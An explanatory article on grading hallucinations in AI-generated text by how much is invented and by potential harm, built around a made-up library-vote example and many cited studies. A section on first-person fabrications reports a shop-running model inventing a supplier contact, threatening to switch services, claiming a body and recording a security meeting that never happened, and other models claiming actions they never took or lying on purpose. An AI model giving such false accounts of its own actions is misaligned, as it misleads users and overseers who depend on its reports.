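# Severity and Believability of Fabrications in AI-Generated Text

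## What is being graded: false statements, their severity and their believability

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to summarise documents, answer questions and draft reports, but the text sometimes contains false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. These range from one wrong digit in an otherwise accurate sentence to invented witnesses, quotations and events. Anyone comparing two models, or deciding whether one is fit for a job, therefore needs to know how severe the errors are as well as how many there are.

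Researchers have no agreed definition of "hallucination". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want that to be the definition. They would not count a wrong answer that opens with "I am not sure but maybe", because that wording warns the reader to check the answer and a confident error does not.

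A broader definition suits grading better. A *hallucination* is any content in generated text that its source or the facts do not support, whatever the cause. A false claim still counts if it contains a *hedge*, a word such as "might" or "possibly" that marks the claim as uncertain. Excluding hedged falsehoods would make it impossible to study what difference the hedge makes. Rates measured under this definition are not comparable with rates measured under the strict one.

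Two narrower terms describe what the model did. An *alteration* is a true statement in which the model has changed one detail, such as a number, name or date, to a false one. A *fabrication* is a person, source, quotation, object or event that the model made up.

### An example: the Elm Street library

Take a source of one sentence: "The council voted 6 to 3 on 4 March to close the Elm Street library." The council, the vote and the library are made up for illustration, and so are these four summaries of the sentence:

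- (a) The council voted 7 to 2 on 4 March to close the Elm Street library.
- (b) To save money, the council voted 6 to 3 on 4 March to close the Elm Street library.
- (c) The council voted 6 to 3 on 4 March to close the Elm Street library. "We kept it open for as long as we could," said Councillor Denise Pruitt.
- (d) The council voted 6 to 3 on 4 March to close the Elm Street library. Before the vote a retired teacher stood up to speak. She had taken her pupils to the library every Friday for thirty years. Halfway through she began to weep, and the chair stopped the meeting.

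Output (a) is an alteration. Output (b) gives an unsupported reason for a real decision, so it is a hallucination but neither an alteration nor a fabrication. Councillor Pruitt and her remark in (c) are fabrications, as are the teacher and the scene around her in (d).

### Contradicting or adding, source or world

The altered vote contradicts the source, which is usually called intrinsic hallucination. The other three outputs add to the source without contradicting it, and the usual name for this is extrinsic hallucination.

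*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (Van Deemter, 2024) restates the distinction in terms of logical consequence. Suppose the input describes a cheap Italian restaurant. The output "An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" is too strong, because the input follows from it but it does not follow from the input. "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the input. This analysis classes outputs (b), (c) and (d) alike as too strong, although (b) adds three words and (d) adds a scene. Van Deemter concedes that logical consequence can show that a text adds information, but not how much.

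In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries and ranked sentences that contradict the source as less faithful than those that merely lack support. By that ranking, the altered vote is the worst of the four library outputs, and the weeping teacher is milder. They call the unsupported class "Fabricated", and it covers about 12% of the sentences. The label doesn't require an invented person or event. One sentence received it only because of an unsupported claim that a golfer had tied a record.

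Graders also have to choose what counts as the truth. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions might not, because the reply is true. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the source, so an output can be faithful but false, or unfaithful but true. If the source in the library example had misreported the count and the real vote had been 7 to 2, output (a) would be unfaithful but true.

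Liu and colleagues ask every evaluator to state which reference fixes what is true, which part of it the model could see, and how to resolve conflicts between sources. They count only claims that the reference shows to be false. They label a claim that the reference cannot settle "unknown" and do not automatically treat it as a hallucination. The broad definition above also counts unsupported claims. The library source does not give the council's motive, so "to save money" counts under that definition, even if it later turns out to be right.

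There is a decent case for judging statements against the real world instead of the source. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, studied programs that write basketball reports from tables of statistics. A table may record that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home without naming the city. A report that places the game in Memphis goes beyond the data but is nearly always correct, and Thomson and colleagues mark it as an error only if the game took place elsewhere. They did not want to discourage useful inferences, and they found claims about the real world easier for knowledgeable people to check. In the library example, however, the source is easier to check. Comparing (c) with it takes seconds, while finding out whether a Councillor Pruitt ever spoke means ringing the council.

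### The trouble with yes-or-no labels

In a September 2025 blog post, *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Ehud Reiter objected to treating hallucination as binary. One reason is that some hallucinations do more harm than others. If a program summarising a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, but wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting would probably have no effect. A system that hallucinates more may therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations do harm.

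*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) reports on 60 passages in short hotel descriptions that paid annotators (people who label errors in text by written rules) had marked as errors. Of these, 32 contained no error, 13 were unlikely to draw a complaint, 13 might draw one, and only 2 were serious enough to bring a demand for compensation or a real risk to the company's reputation. A yes-or-no count gives those 2 the same weight as the 26 lesser errors.

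Reiter also considers statements that are true but misleading. In a basketball report by one of the programs that Thomson and colleagues studied, Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15, but he was playing for the other team. Reiter would call a statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally true. A sentence about the library could mislead in the same way: "On 4 March three councillors voted against closing the Elm Street library." The source supports every word, but a reader could conclude that the library had been saved. The broad definition can cover such cases if "content" includes what an ordinary reader would infer from a sentence.

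Careful people disagree on some cases. Thomson and colleagues' annotators split over whether a team's "frontcourt" had done most of the damage, because some understood the word to mean three players and others two. Reiter asks whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". Schmidtová and colleagues accept phrases such as "a local gem" because they are common in advertising.

Inferences are the hardest statements to grade. Ding and colleagues used a separate label for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge, and about 9% of their sentences received it. One summary said Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters golf tournament, where the article mentioned only a green jacket, which the winner wears. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), on machine-written clinical notes, is more lenient, accepting any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw from the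 symptoms, but never an unmentioned drug, dose or test. A comparable rule for local news might well allow "to save money", and output (b) would then no longer be counted.

### Three things that "severity" can mean

*Severity* is the grade that someone gives a falsehood. Published scales base that grade on quite different criteria, so a grade means little unless the reader knows its basis.

One basis for grading severity is the *extent of invention*, meaning how much of a false passage has no counterpart in the source or in reality. It is small for the altered vote and large for the weeping teacher. Scales with labels such as mild, moderate and alarming use this basis.

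Another is *consequence*, the harm that could follow if a reader acted on the falsehood. Clinical scales that separate major from minor errors work this way. So does *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read Indian outpatient prescriptions. It puts invented medicines in its top tier, because they can directly harm a patient, and invented clinical values below them.

"Severity" is also used to refer to how hard an error is to detect, sometimes in a surprising direction. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts hallucinations into "evident" and "subtle" ones and describes the evident ones as more severe. Its evident conflicts include misspelled names and incorrect numbers, which anyone with the source can check quickly. Under that scheme, the altered vote is severe partly because it is easy to catch. Someone worried about readers being deceived would rank the subtle hallucinations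 as more severe.

These properties don't always increase together. Suppose that residents have 21 days from the vote to lodge an objection. A summary that moves the vote from 4 March to 14 March changes only one figure, but a resident who trusts it may miss the deadline. The passage about the weeping teacher is three sentences long but does that resident no harm. The misleading sentence about the three councillors contains nothing invented, yet a reader who believes it might never object.

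The difficulty of detecting a false statement is also distinct from its severity. In *MedHallu* (2025), a test of how well language models spot false medical answers, the models caught 76.6% of the answers with fabricated methods or evidence, but only 54% of those that misled through incomplete information. Human readers also differ in what they find plausible. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), which covers medical images reconstructed by software, notes that a distortion may look plausible to a patient and obviously wrong to a doctor. The same distortion can be harmless in one part of an image and lead to a misdiagnosis in another.

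A severity grade should therefore be explicitly based on either how much was invented or how serious the consequences are. How hard a fabrication is to detect should be measured separately, because it depends on the reader and the resources they have available.

### Believability as a separate record

A *credibility device* is a feature of wording or content that makes a statement easier to believe without being evidence for it. Output (c) contains two possible examples, a full name and direct speech. Polished prose may be another. Van Deemter warns that readers are more likely to take a well-written falsehood seriously than a badly written one.

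Devices are easy to confuse with severity, but a device can change while severity stays the same. In output (b), changing "possibly to save money" to "to save money" removes the hedge but keeps the invented motive. The consequence also stays the same, since it is the harm that follows *if* a reader acts, though a reader may be more or less likely to act. Devices are also distinct from difficulty of detection. Councillor Pruitt's name makes the quotation more lifelike, but it also gives a sceptic something to look up in the list of council members. An annotator can mark the name on the page, but finding out how many readers it fooled requires testing them.

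One phrase can belong under both headings. If output (b) had read "to save £140,000 a year, according to a council report", the figure and the report would be both further inventions and credibility devices. A grader can record both facts, but combining them into a single number is a mistake. *Tone Matters* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, does this. It uses a second model to score each answer's severity from 1 to 5, based on both the confidence and the specificity of the unsupported content. A rise from 3 to 4 could mean that the answering model invented more detail, or that it worded the same invention more firmly.

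### What counts as one error

The number of errors in output (d) depends on the *unit of judgement*, the piece of text or meaning that receives a label. Ding and colleagues list eleven test collections, whose units include single words, longer spans, sentences, citations and whole responses. Other researchers first break a text into separate claims. Here is one reasonable count for the library outputs.

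| Output | Spans | Claims | Sentences | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) altered vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) unsupported reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (c) invented councillor | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (d) weeping teacher | 1 | 5 or more | 3 | 1 |

Counting hallucinations by span or by response gives an invented scene the same weight as a wrong vote count. *Prevalence*, the share of responses or sentences with at least one hallucination, also does not distinguish the two when the unit is the response.

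Grading individual claims separates the outputs better, but a claim has no natural size. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares two programs on a short text stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. One program extracts four small facts and the other extracts two fuller claims. If only the year is wrong, the text scores three out of four with the first program but one out of two with the second, because the wrong year makes the whole population claim false. *TriQua*'s own method scores the core fact and each qualifier separately, so a wrong year loses only the credit for that qualifier.

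Even with a fixed unit, an error may have no single location. Thomson and colleagues imagine the sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had six rebounds" when those figures belong to another player. The sentence contains one wrong name or two wrong numbers, depending on whether the annotator takes the numbers or the name as correct. In a similar real sentence, one annotator marked seven errors and another marked nine. Annotators were supposed to find the smallest possible set of corrections, but this requires a search, and Thomson and colleagues doubt that either reading is the correct one in any deeper sense.

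*RxScribe Bench* avoids some of this by counting events, so an invented medicine counts once, however many columns of the prescription table it fills. The benchmark's earlier method pooled every field and column, so one invented medicine could be counted several times.

Whether hallucinations are counted by response or by span can change which model ranks higher. Niu and colleagues had annotators check 2,965 responses from each of several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. GPT-3.5 did slightly better by response, with hallucinations in 401 responses to GPT-4's 406, but worse by span, with 533 hallucinated spans to GPT-4's 485. The span counts were also less reliable, as pairs of annotators agreed on only 78.8% of spans, compared with 91.8% of responses.

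## Grading a falsehood by how much of it is invented

Grading a falsehood by how much of it is invented separates a wrong number from an invented scene, which counting spans or responses cannot do. A grader can ask what would have to exist or have happened for the statement to be true, and then how much of that is missing. In output (a), the altered library vote, everything except the count matches the source, while nothing in the source supports the weeping teacher, her pupils or the interrupted meeting in output (d).

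### Six grades, from a wrong detail to an invented event

This test gives a rough order of six grades. One grade needs a source that reports someone's opinion, so suppose the library source had a second sentence: "The mayor called the closure unavoidable."

| Grade | Kind of falsehood | Example | Library output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong detail | The council voted 7 to 2 | (a) |
| 2 | Lost or changed attribution | "The closure was unavoidable", stated as fact | none |
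| 3 | Unsupported interpretation | The council acted to save money | (b) |
| 4 | Invented source or person | "According to a council report", when there is no report | part of (c) |
| 5 | Invented quotation | Councillor Pruitt's remark | (c) |
| 6 | Invented event or personal anecdote | The retired teacher's speech and tears | (d) |

The four outputs get grades 1, 3, 5 and 6. Output (c) contains both an invented councillor and an invented remark, so it gets the higher of the two grades. Grade 1 is an alteration. In grades 2 and 3, the summary goes beyond the source without inventing a person or thing. Grades 4 to 6 are fabrications, and invented objects, such as a bank account, belong in grade 4 with invented sources and people.

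Each step up the scale adds something that would have to exist in the source or the world for the statement to be true. If a summary credits the mayor's opinion to the head librarian, only the name has changed, but a real person now appears to hold a view she never expressed. An unsupported motive is a claim that nobody made. An invented report is a further step because it requires a document that doesn't exist. An invented quotation requires a speaker, an occasion and exact words, and an invented event requires people and a sequence of actions.

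The step from grade 4 to grade 5 is the hardest to defend. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of models for detecting hallucinations, puts made-up people and things in one class and made-up claims or quotes about real ones in another, but does not rank the two. A remark falsely credited to the real mayor involves no invented person, so a grader could reasonably place it below an invented councillor. It ranks higher here because a quotation is a claim that somebody spoke particular words, while a bare name is only a claim that somebody exists. Graders who disagree can swap the two grades, but only before they start grading.

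A detail can be a grade 1 error only if a correct version of it exists. If output (d) had said that forty people watched the teacher speak, the number would be another part of the invented scene rather than a numerical error, because there is no true figure for it to replace.

The grades are also only ranks. An invented event is not six times as invented as a wrong vote count, so an average grade of 3.5 has no clear meaning. The highest grade in a document doesn't describe the whole document either, since twenty wrong figures in a budget summary may leave less of it true than one invented name would. Reporting the number of errors in each grade is better.

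### Mild, moderate and alarming

The first well-known scheme with graded labels came from Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They prompted 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with *New York Times* tweets, which they treated as true, and with false headlines collected by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each model wrote 5,000 passages, half on each kind of prompt, and paid annotators labelled all 75,000 sentence by sentence.

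Rawte and colleagues call the two kinds of prompt "orientations". They call a hallucination in response to a true prompt a "factual mirage" and one in response to a false prompt a "silver lining". A false prompt contains a *false premise*, a made-up thing that the user's question treats as real.

Each orientation has an intrinsic and an extrinsic form, defined differently from the usual sense, in which intrinsic errors contradict the source and extrinsic ones add to it. An intrinsic factual mirage adds something to a correct answer, as in the paper's example of a reply that gives Paris as the capital of France and then calls it the world fashion capital. An extrinsic factual mirage gets the facts wrong. A response to a false prompt is intrinsic if its story is unconvincing and extrinsic if its story is detailed and persuasive, so the classification takes believability into account before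 anyone assigns a degree of severity.

The scheme also has six categories. Adding up the figures that the paper prints for each one gives these totals:

| Category | What it covers | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual voice | Invented quotations, from real or fictional speakers | 42,544 | 38% |
| Generated golem | Invented people | 18,971 | 17% |
| Geographic erratum | Wrong places | 18,812 | 17% |
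| Numeric nuisance | Wrong dates, ages, sums and other numbers | 16,245 | 14% |
| Time wrap | Events from different periods run together | 12,170 | 11% |
| Acronym ambiguity | Wrong expansions of acronyms | 4,310 | 4% |

The dataset contains 113,052 sentences, not the roughly 129,000 that the preprint states. Its table gives 33,168 sentences for the intrinsic silver linings, but the six figures in that column add up to 16,584, exactly half. Somebody seems to have counted the column twice. The error overstates the size of the dataset but doesn't change the ranking of the categories.

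Invented quotations are the largest category by a wide margin, but some sentences also fit the invented people category, and annotators could choose only one. For example, one model, prompted about the earthquake in Turkey, described a rescuer named Hasan Cetin and quoted him on the joy of seeing somebody come out of the ruins alive. Rawte and colleagues found no evidence that he exists and use him as their example of an invented person, though "invented quotation" would have been equally correct. The two categories' combined share, 54% of the labelled sentences, is therefore safer to cite than either figure alone.

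Severity has three degrees. A *mild* hallucination has a superficial impact. A *moderate* one introduces facts that are "either fictitious or tangential to the topic at hand". An *alarming* one adds information that is radically unlike the topic of the prompt. Because mild is defined by impact, moderate by truth or relevance, and alarming by distance from the topic, the three degrees do not form a single scale.

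One sentence can therefore fit all three grades. Suppose a summary of the library vote ended with "The mayor has a cat called Biscuit." The sentence is mild because the cat makes no difference to anyone, moderate because the cat is fictitious, and alarming because the cat has nothing to do with closing a library.

One of the paper's examples shows the opposite problem. Given the false headline that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk were getting married, a model described a wedding in California on a Thursday, with 50 guests and an ex-husband of Harris's playing the saxophone. It added that the couple had met on the campaign trail in 2007 and that Musk had proposed on a beach in August 2019. Rawte and colleagues label this passage alarming, and most people would agree, but it does not fit their own definition of alarming because it never leaves the topic of the prompt.

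The paper's appendix has a different definition that fits the example better and is close to grading by extent of invention. Annotators grade a sentence as mild if a little of its information is "delusional", moderate if part of it is, and alarming if all of it is. The wedding is alarming by this rule. Hasan Cetin's grade may change, because he is fictitious but on topic, which is moderate by the main text's definition, while a sentence wholly about him is alarming by the appendix's definition.

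Grading by how much of a sentence is invented has its own weakness, because the share depends on how the text is divided into sentences. Councillor Pruitt's remark fills a sentence in output (c) and so counts as completely invented. If the summary had read "The council voted 6 to 3 on 4 March to close the Elm Street library, which Councillor Denise Pruitt said it had kept open for as long as it could", almost as much would be invented, but half the sentence would be true and the grade would fall to moderate. The estimate is also subjective, and annotators agreed less about degree than about category.

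The examples labeled "alarming" differ greatly in how much they invent. In one, a model wrote that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 to mark the centenary of "the European Civil War" instead of the French Revolution. That is one wrong name in an otherwise true sentence, grade 1 in the order above, yet another example with the same label invents an entire wedding. The paper is also inconsistent about numbers. It classifies wrong numbers as mild but labels its own example, a false figure for layoffs at Twitter, moderate.

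In the wedding example, the user supplied the false premise that the couple had married, and the model added the guests, the saxophone and the beach. The model's grade should depend on what it added. A reply that only wished the couple well would have accepted the falsehood without adding to it. Graders can make this distinction if they record whether the prompt was false, as Rawte and colleagues do.

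### An index without the grades

Having collected the degree labels, Rawte and colleagues make little use of them. Their table of counts does not divide the sentences by degree. Neither does the Hallucination Vulnerability Index, the score from 0 to 100 by which they rank the 15 models and which they recommend to policymakers. Apart from a summation sign, the formula is:

HVI = 100/(2U) × [(N − N_EFM) × (1 − P_EFM + δ₁) + (N − N_ESL) × (1 − P_ESL + δ₂)]

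Here U is the number of sentences a model wrote and N is the number that contain hallucinations. N_EFM and N_ESL are the numbers of extrinsic factual mirages and extrinsic silver linings. The paper does not define P, which is presumably the matching share of sentences. The two δ terms are adjustments based on the model's rank. No term represents severity (mild, moderate or alarming), so relabelling every mild sentence as alarming would leave the index unchanged.

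The formula also seems to conflict with the paper's view of severity. Rawte and colleagues consider extrinsic hallucinations riskier because a reader cannot check them against the prompt. Suppose two models each write 100 sentences, 40 of them with hallucinations, and both δ terms are zero. If the first model has 10 extrinsic hallucinations of each orientation, its index is 27. If the second has 20 of each, its index is 16, which rates it as less vulnerable even though all its hallucinations are extrinsic. The severity of a model's inventions should therefore be judged from the labelled sentences, not the index.

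### Errors that the categories miss

None of the six categories covers a lost attribution or an unsupported reading of a document, though these are the usual errors in some kinds of work. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) applied the scheme to questions a reporter might ask about a set of documents. They collected 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, nearly all of them news articles and legal papers, and put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources. The tools had 10, 100 or all 300 documents to work from. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination.

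One of the three researchers labelled every response and put almost all of the hallucinations in "miscellaneous". Many of them described a document in a way it did not support, for instance as written for a general audience, which is a grade 3 error. Others dropped an attribution, which is a grade 2 error. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Some responses kept part of the attribution, in phrases such as "is seen as", but left out whose view it was.

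When nearly every error is labeled "miscellaneous", readers can't tell from the labels what went wrong. The scheme's six categories suit models that write freely from a one-line prompt and have to supply their own details. Tools that are given documents have plenty of real names and figures to use, which may be why they make errors of interpretation instead. Hagar and colleagues conclude that the problem in such tasks is not fabrication, which is a little too strong because their results include several invented quotations.

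It is hard to tell how well the categories covered the original dataset, because annotators also had a "miscellaneous" label there but the table of counts has no row for it. The categories also don't include invented events. An annotator labeling the Harris and Musk wedding could have filed the 50 guests under wrong numbers and the saxophonist under invented people, but would have had no category for the wedding itself.

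Hagar and colleagues graded half of the hallucinations they found moderate and 14% alarming. They reworded the degrees, so these figures are not comparable with any from the original scheme. Moderate now means clearly false but plausible-seeming, and alarming means fundamentally distorted or completely fabricated. The new wording is closer to grading how much is invented, but the moderate grade now depends partly on how believable the error is. Their example of an alarming error is a ChatGPT response that presented a ban as an answer to Chinese policy, which the document it cited did not say. The invented claim supplies a motive, much as "to save money" does in output (b), and would get grade 3.

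The percentages also rest on few cases, and the paper is inconsistent about how many responses each tool gave. The methods section lists 10 responses for ChatGPT, because it could not take 300 documents, and 15 for Gemini, but the results section reverses these numbers. Both versions give ChatGPT and Gemini a rate of 40%, but only the methods section's counts fit the other figures. Faulty responses contained on average 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. With 6 faulty responses from Gemini, 2 from NotebookLM and 4 from ChatGPT, the total is 36 hallucinations, and the 5 alarming ones are 14% of them, as the paper states. The results section's counts give 31 hallucinations and 16%. If 36 is right, two-thirds of the graded errors came from six Gemini responses, so the mix of grades mostly reflects those six.

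### The mix of grades depends on the task

Short factual questions produce a different mix of errors again. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in 4,000 Arabic answers from one small model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, to questions about Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Of the 2,419 errors they marked, 58.9% contradicted a known fact, 27.4% involved problems with evidence or its attribution, and only 11.1% were fabrications. The rest were faulty logic and unusable answers.

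The most common kind of error is typically very small. When asked which chapter of the Qur'an has two places for prostration, the model correctly named Surah al-Hajj, and its only error was to put the second place at verse 29 instead of verse 77.

One model wrote every answer, so the large differences between subjects cannot come from differences between models. In science, 92.6% of the errors contradicted a fact. In geography, 59.1% contradicted a fact and 28.7% were fabrications, the highest share of fabrications in any subject. In Islamic knowledge, 60.9% were errors of evidence and attribution, such as tying a claim to the wrong verse. A model that looks prone to small errors on one set of questions may therefore look prone to invention on another, so a severity profile means little without a description of the task.

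The classes of Bekhouche and colleagues only roughly match the six grades. When asked which prophet built ships, and in which verses, the model answered Moses instead of Noah and gave the wrong verses. The corpus labels this a wrong attribution to a source, while a grader using the six grades would count two wrong details. The length of a marked passage is also a poor measure of invention, because the annotators marked the whole answer when it was too garbled to understand, and gibberish may contain nothing invented.

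### References: invented or only corrupted

A reference is a good test of the order because it has a few separate parts, each of which a grader can look up. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false references from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had found the references in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers it scanned.

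Ansari calls 66 of the references total fabrications. One credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars that never appeared in the journal cited. Another 27 combine real and false parts. Of the remaining seven, four have a working link or preprint number that leads to a different paper, and two contain placeholder text such as "Firstname Lastname". The last has a plausible title that matches nothing its supposed author wrote.

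A completely fabricated reference counts as an invented source and gets grade 4. Partly corrupted references do not all get the same grade. One names MuSR, a real paper on testing how models reason. It omits two authors, adds someone who was not an author, and gives the wrong conference and year, but a reader can still find the paper by searching for its title. These errors count as wrong details, grade 1. Another reference lists nine power engineering researchers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but its title, volume, issue and page numbers are all wrong. A reader might find the real paper through its authors, or might conclude that the nine had written a second one.

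A workable rule is to ask whether the reference still identifies one particular work that the writer could have meant. If it does, the false parts are wrong details, however many there are. Otherwise, the source is invented, even if the authors and the journal are real. The power engineering reference is a borderline case under this rule, and a grader would have to say how they classified it and why.

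The coding procedure gave each of the 100 references a primary and a secondary category of failure. Ansari describes it as a critical finding that every reference combined at least two kinds of failure, but the procedure guaranteed that result. Of the 66 references coded as total fabrications, 50 have a plausible title as their second failure. This pairing, the most common, is also close to automatic, because a made-up reference in a technical paper would look odd with any other kind of title.

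Ansari rates total fabrications "easy" to detect, partly corrupted references "hard" and those with a misleading link "very hard". These ratings are one person's judgement, not measurements. The sample cannot be used to test them because it contains only references that got past the reviewers, including total fabrications and the placeholder "Firstname Lastname". Testing the ratings would require knowing how many references of each kind the reviewers saw and how many they caught.

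The ratings are more convincing for software. A single search will show that no article by John Smith and Jane Doe exists, while finding the fault in the MuSR reference requires comparing every author, the conference and the year with the real record. This difference may also have affected the sample, because GPTZero's tool flags references it cannot verify and may accept a slightly corrupted one. If so, the 27% figure understates how common partial corruption is.

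One of the total fabrications, a reference to a paper on depth estimation, had appeared in an earlier preprint by other researchers, who later corrected it. Ansari suspects that a model learned it from there. The grade does not change, because the paper still does not exist. But a search for the reference may now return a result, which a hurried checker could take as confirmation.

Dead links need similar care, because some of them once worked. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. Across ten models and research agents, most of them now superseded, between 5% and 18% of the links did not work and between 3% and 13% had apparently never existed.

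A system's share of broken links can be much higher than its share of invented ones. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of the links were broken, but only 3.5% looked invented. A grader who treated every broken link as an invented source would have counted nearly three times as many inventions. Four other OpenAI models had no links to pages that had since disappeared, so all their broken links counted as invented. The method wrongly classes a broken link to a real page as invented if nobody archived the page, and it accepts working links to the wrong paper, like Ansari's four.

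### Experiences the model never had

Grade 6 includes invented events in which the model itself supposedly took part. Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced a series of these over two days in the spring of 2025, while it was running a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The shop was part of Project Vend, an experiment Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

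On 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

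Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with security in which it was told that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode.

The conversation with Sarah, the contract signing and the security meeting are all invented events, so they are grade 6. The promise about the blazer is harder to grade because it does not report an event. It does presuppose a body that does not exist, so grade 4, which covers invented objects, seems the nearest fit. Claudius had also, for a time, told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up, and this earlier error is grade 4 as well.

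Other first-person claims are more ordinary. In 2025, the research group Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to have taken actions it had not taken and, in one case, to have a laptop. Some first-person claims misstate a real event instead of inventing one. If a model works on a problem for half a minute and writes that it spent the afternoon on it, the work was real and only the time is wrong, so the claim is grade 1. If it writes that it tested a program on its laptop, both the laptop and the test are invented.

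A grader does not have to decide whether the model was lying, because the extent of invention does not depend on intent. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, models in experiments have occasionally stated an intention to lie and then lied. More often, the falsehood is plainly self-serving but the intention is unknown.

The grader needs something to check the claim against, and a first-person claim usually has no source document. The best substitute is an independent log of the messages the system sent and the tools it used. With such a log, a grader could distinguish Claudius's emails to security, which it did try to send, from the meeting that supposedly followed. Claudius's own notes would not have helped, because they included an account of the meeting.

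## Grading a falsehood by the harm it could do

Grading a falsehood by consequence means asking what would change if a reader acted on it. The answer depends on the reader, so the grader has to choose a reader first.

The library summaries might reach someone who borrows a novel now and then, or a lawyer whose client wants the vote overturned. If the council's rules require more than two-thirds of the votes to close a public building, the real count is the client's best argument, because six votes out of nine is exactly two-thirds.

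| Output | Extent of invention | Harm if the casual reader acts on it | Harm if the lawyer acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) altered vote | Grade 1 | None: the library closes either way | Major: 7 to 2 passes the threshold, so the lawyer may advise against a case the client would have won |
| (b) unsupported reason | Grade 3 | Minor: the reader may blame the council's finances | Moderate: the lawyer may build an argument on a motive the council never gave |
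| (c) invented councillor | Grade 5 | Minor: the reader may write to someone who does not exist | Minor: the lawyer may lose an hour looking for her |
| (d) weeping teacher | Grade 6 | Moderate: the reader may complain about the chair over a scene that never happened | Moderate: the lawyer may argue that the vote was invalid because the chair had stopped the meeting |

The harm to a casual reader roughly tracks how much is invented, but the smallest invention does the most damage to a lawyer. Only a grader who knows the two-thirds rule would see this, so studies of harm usually need graders who know the field.

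### Major and minor errors in clinical notes

In medicine, the reader is usually a clinician and the person at risk is the patient. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) graded notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, changing the instructions or the procedure between experiments, and obtained 450 notes with 12,999 sentences.

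Fifty doctors were paid £5 a note to label errors. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and marked any unsupported sentence as a hallucination. They also checked the 49,590 transcript sentences and marked any clinically relevant content that the notes had left out. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and "minor" otherwise. When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience decided.

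| | Errors | Share of sentences checked | Major | Share of errors that were major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 286 | 16.7% |

A hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major, but omissions were so common that they made up 77% of all major errors. A scale based on how much was invented would miss all of these omissions, because they contain no invented content.

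Asgari and colleagues also sorted the hallucinations into four types:

- Fabrication (82): the note contains information with no basis in the transcript.
- Negation (56): the note denies a clinically relevant fact.
- Contextual (33): the note mixes in a topic that does not belong there.
- Causality (20): the note guesses at the cause of a condition, much as output (b) guesses at the council's motive.

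Their fabrication type covers any unsupported information, not only made-up people, objects and events.

The overall rates reflect the mix of experiments more than GPT-4 itself. In one experiment, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, and its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, 28% of the total. The two best sets of instructions produced only one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

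### Combining likelihood with consequence

A major error in this sense could lead to anything from an unnecessary blood test to a death. Asgari and colleagues therefore graded the major errors again, using a method adapted from the safety assessment of medical devices. They rated each error's likelihood and consequence on five-level scales, then used a grid to convert each pair of ratings into a risk score.

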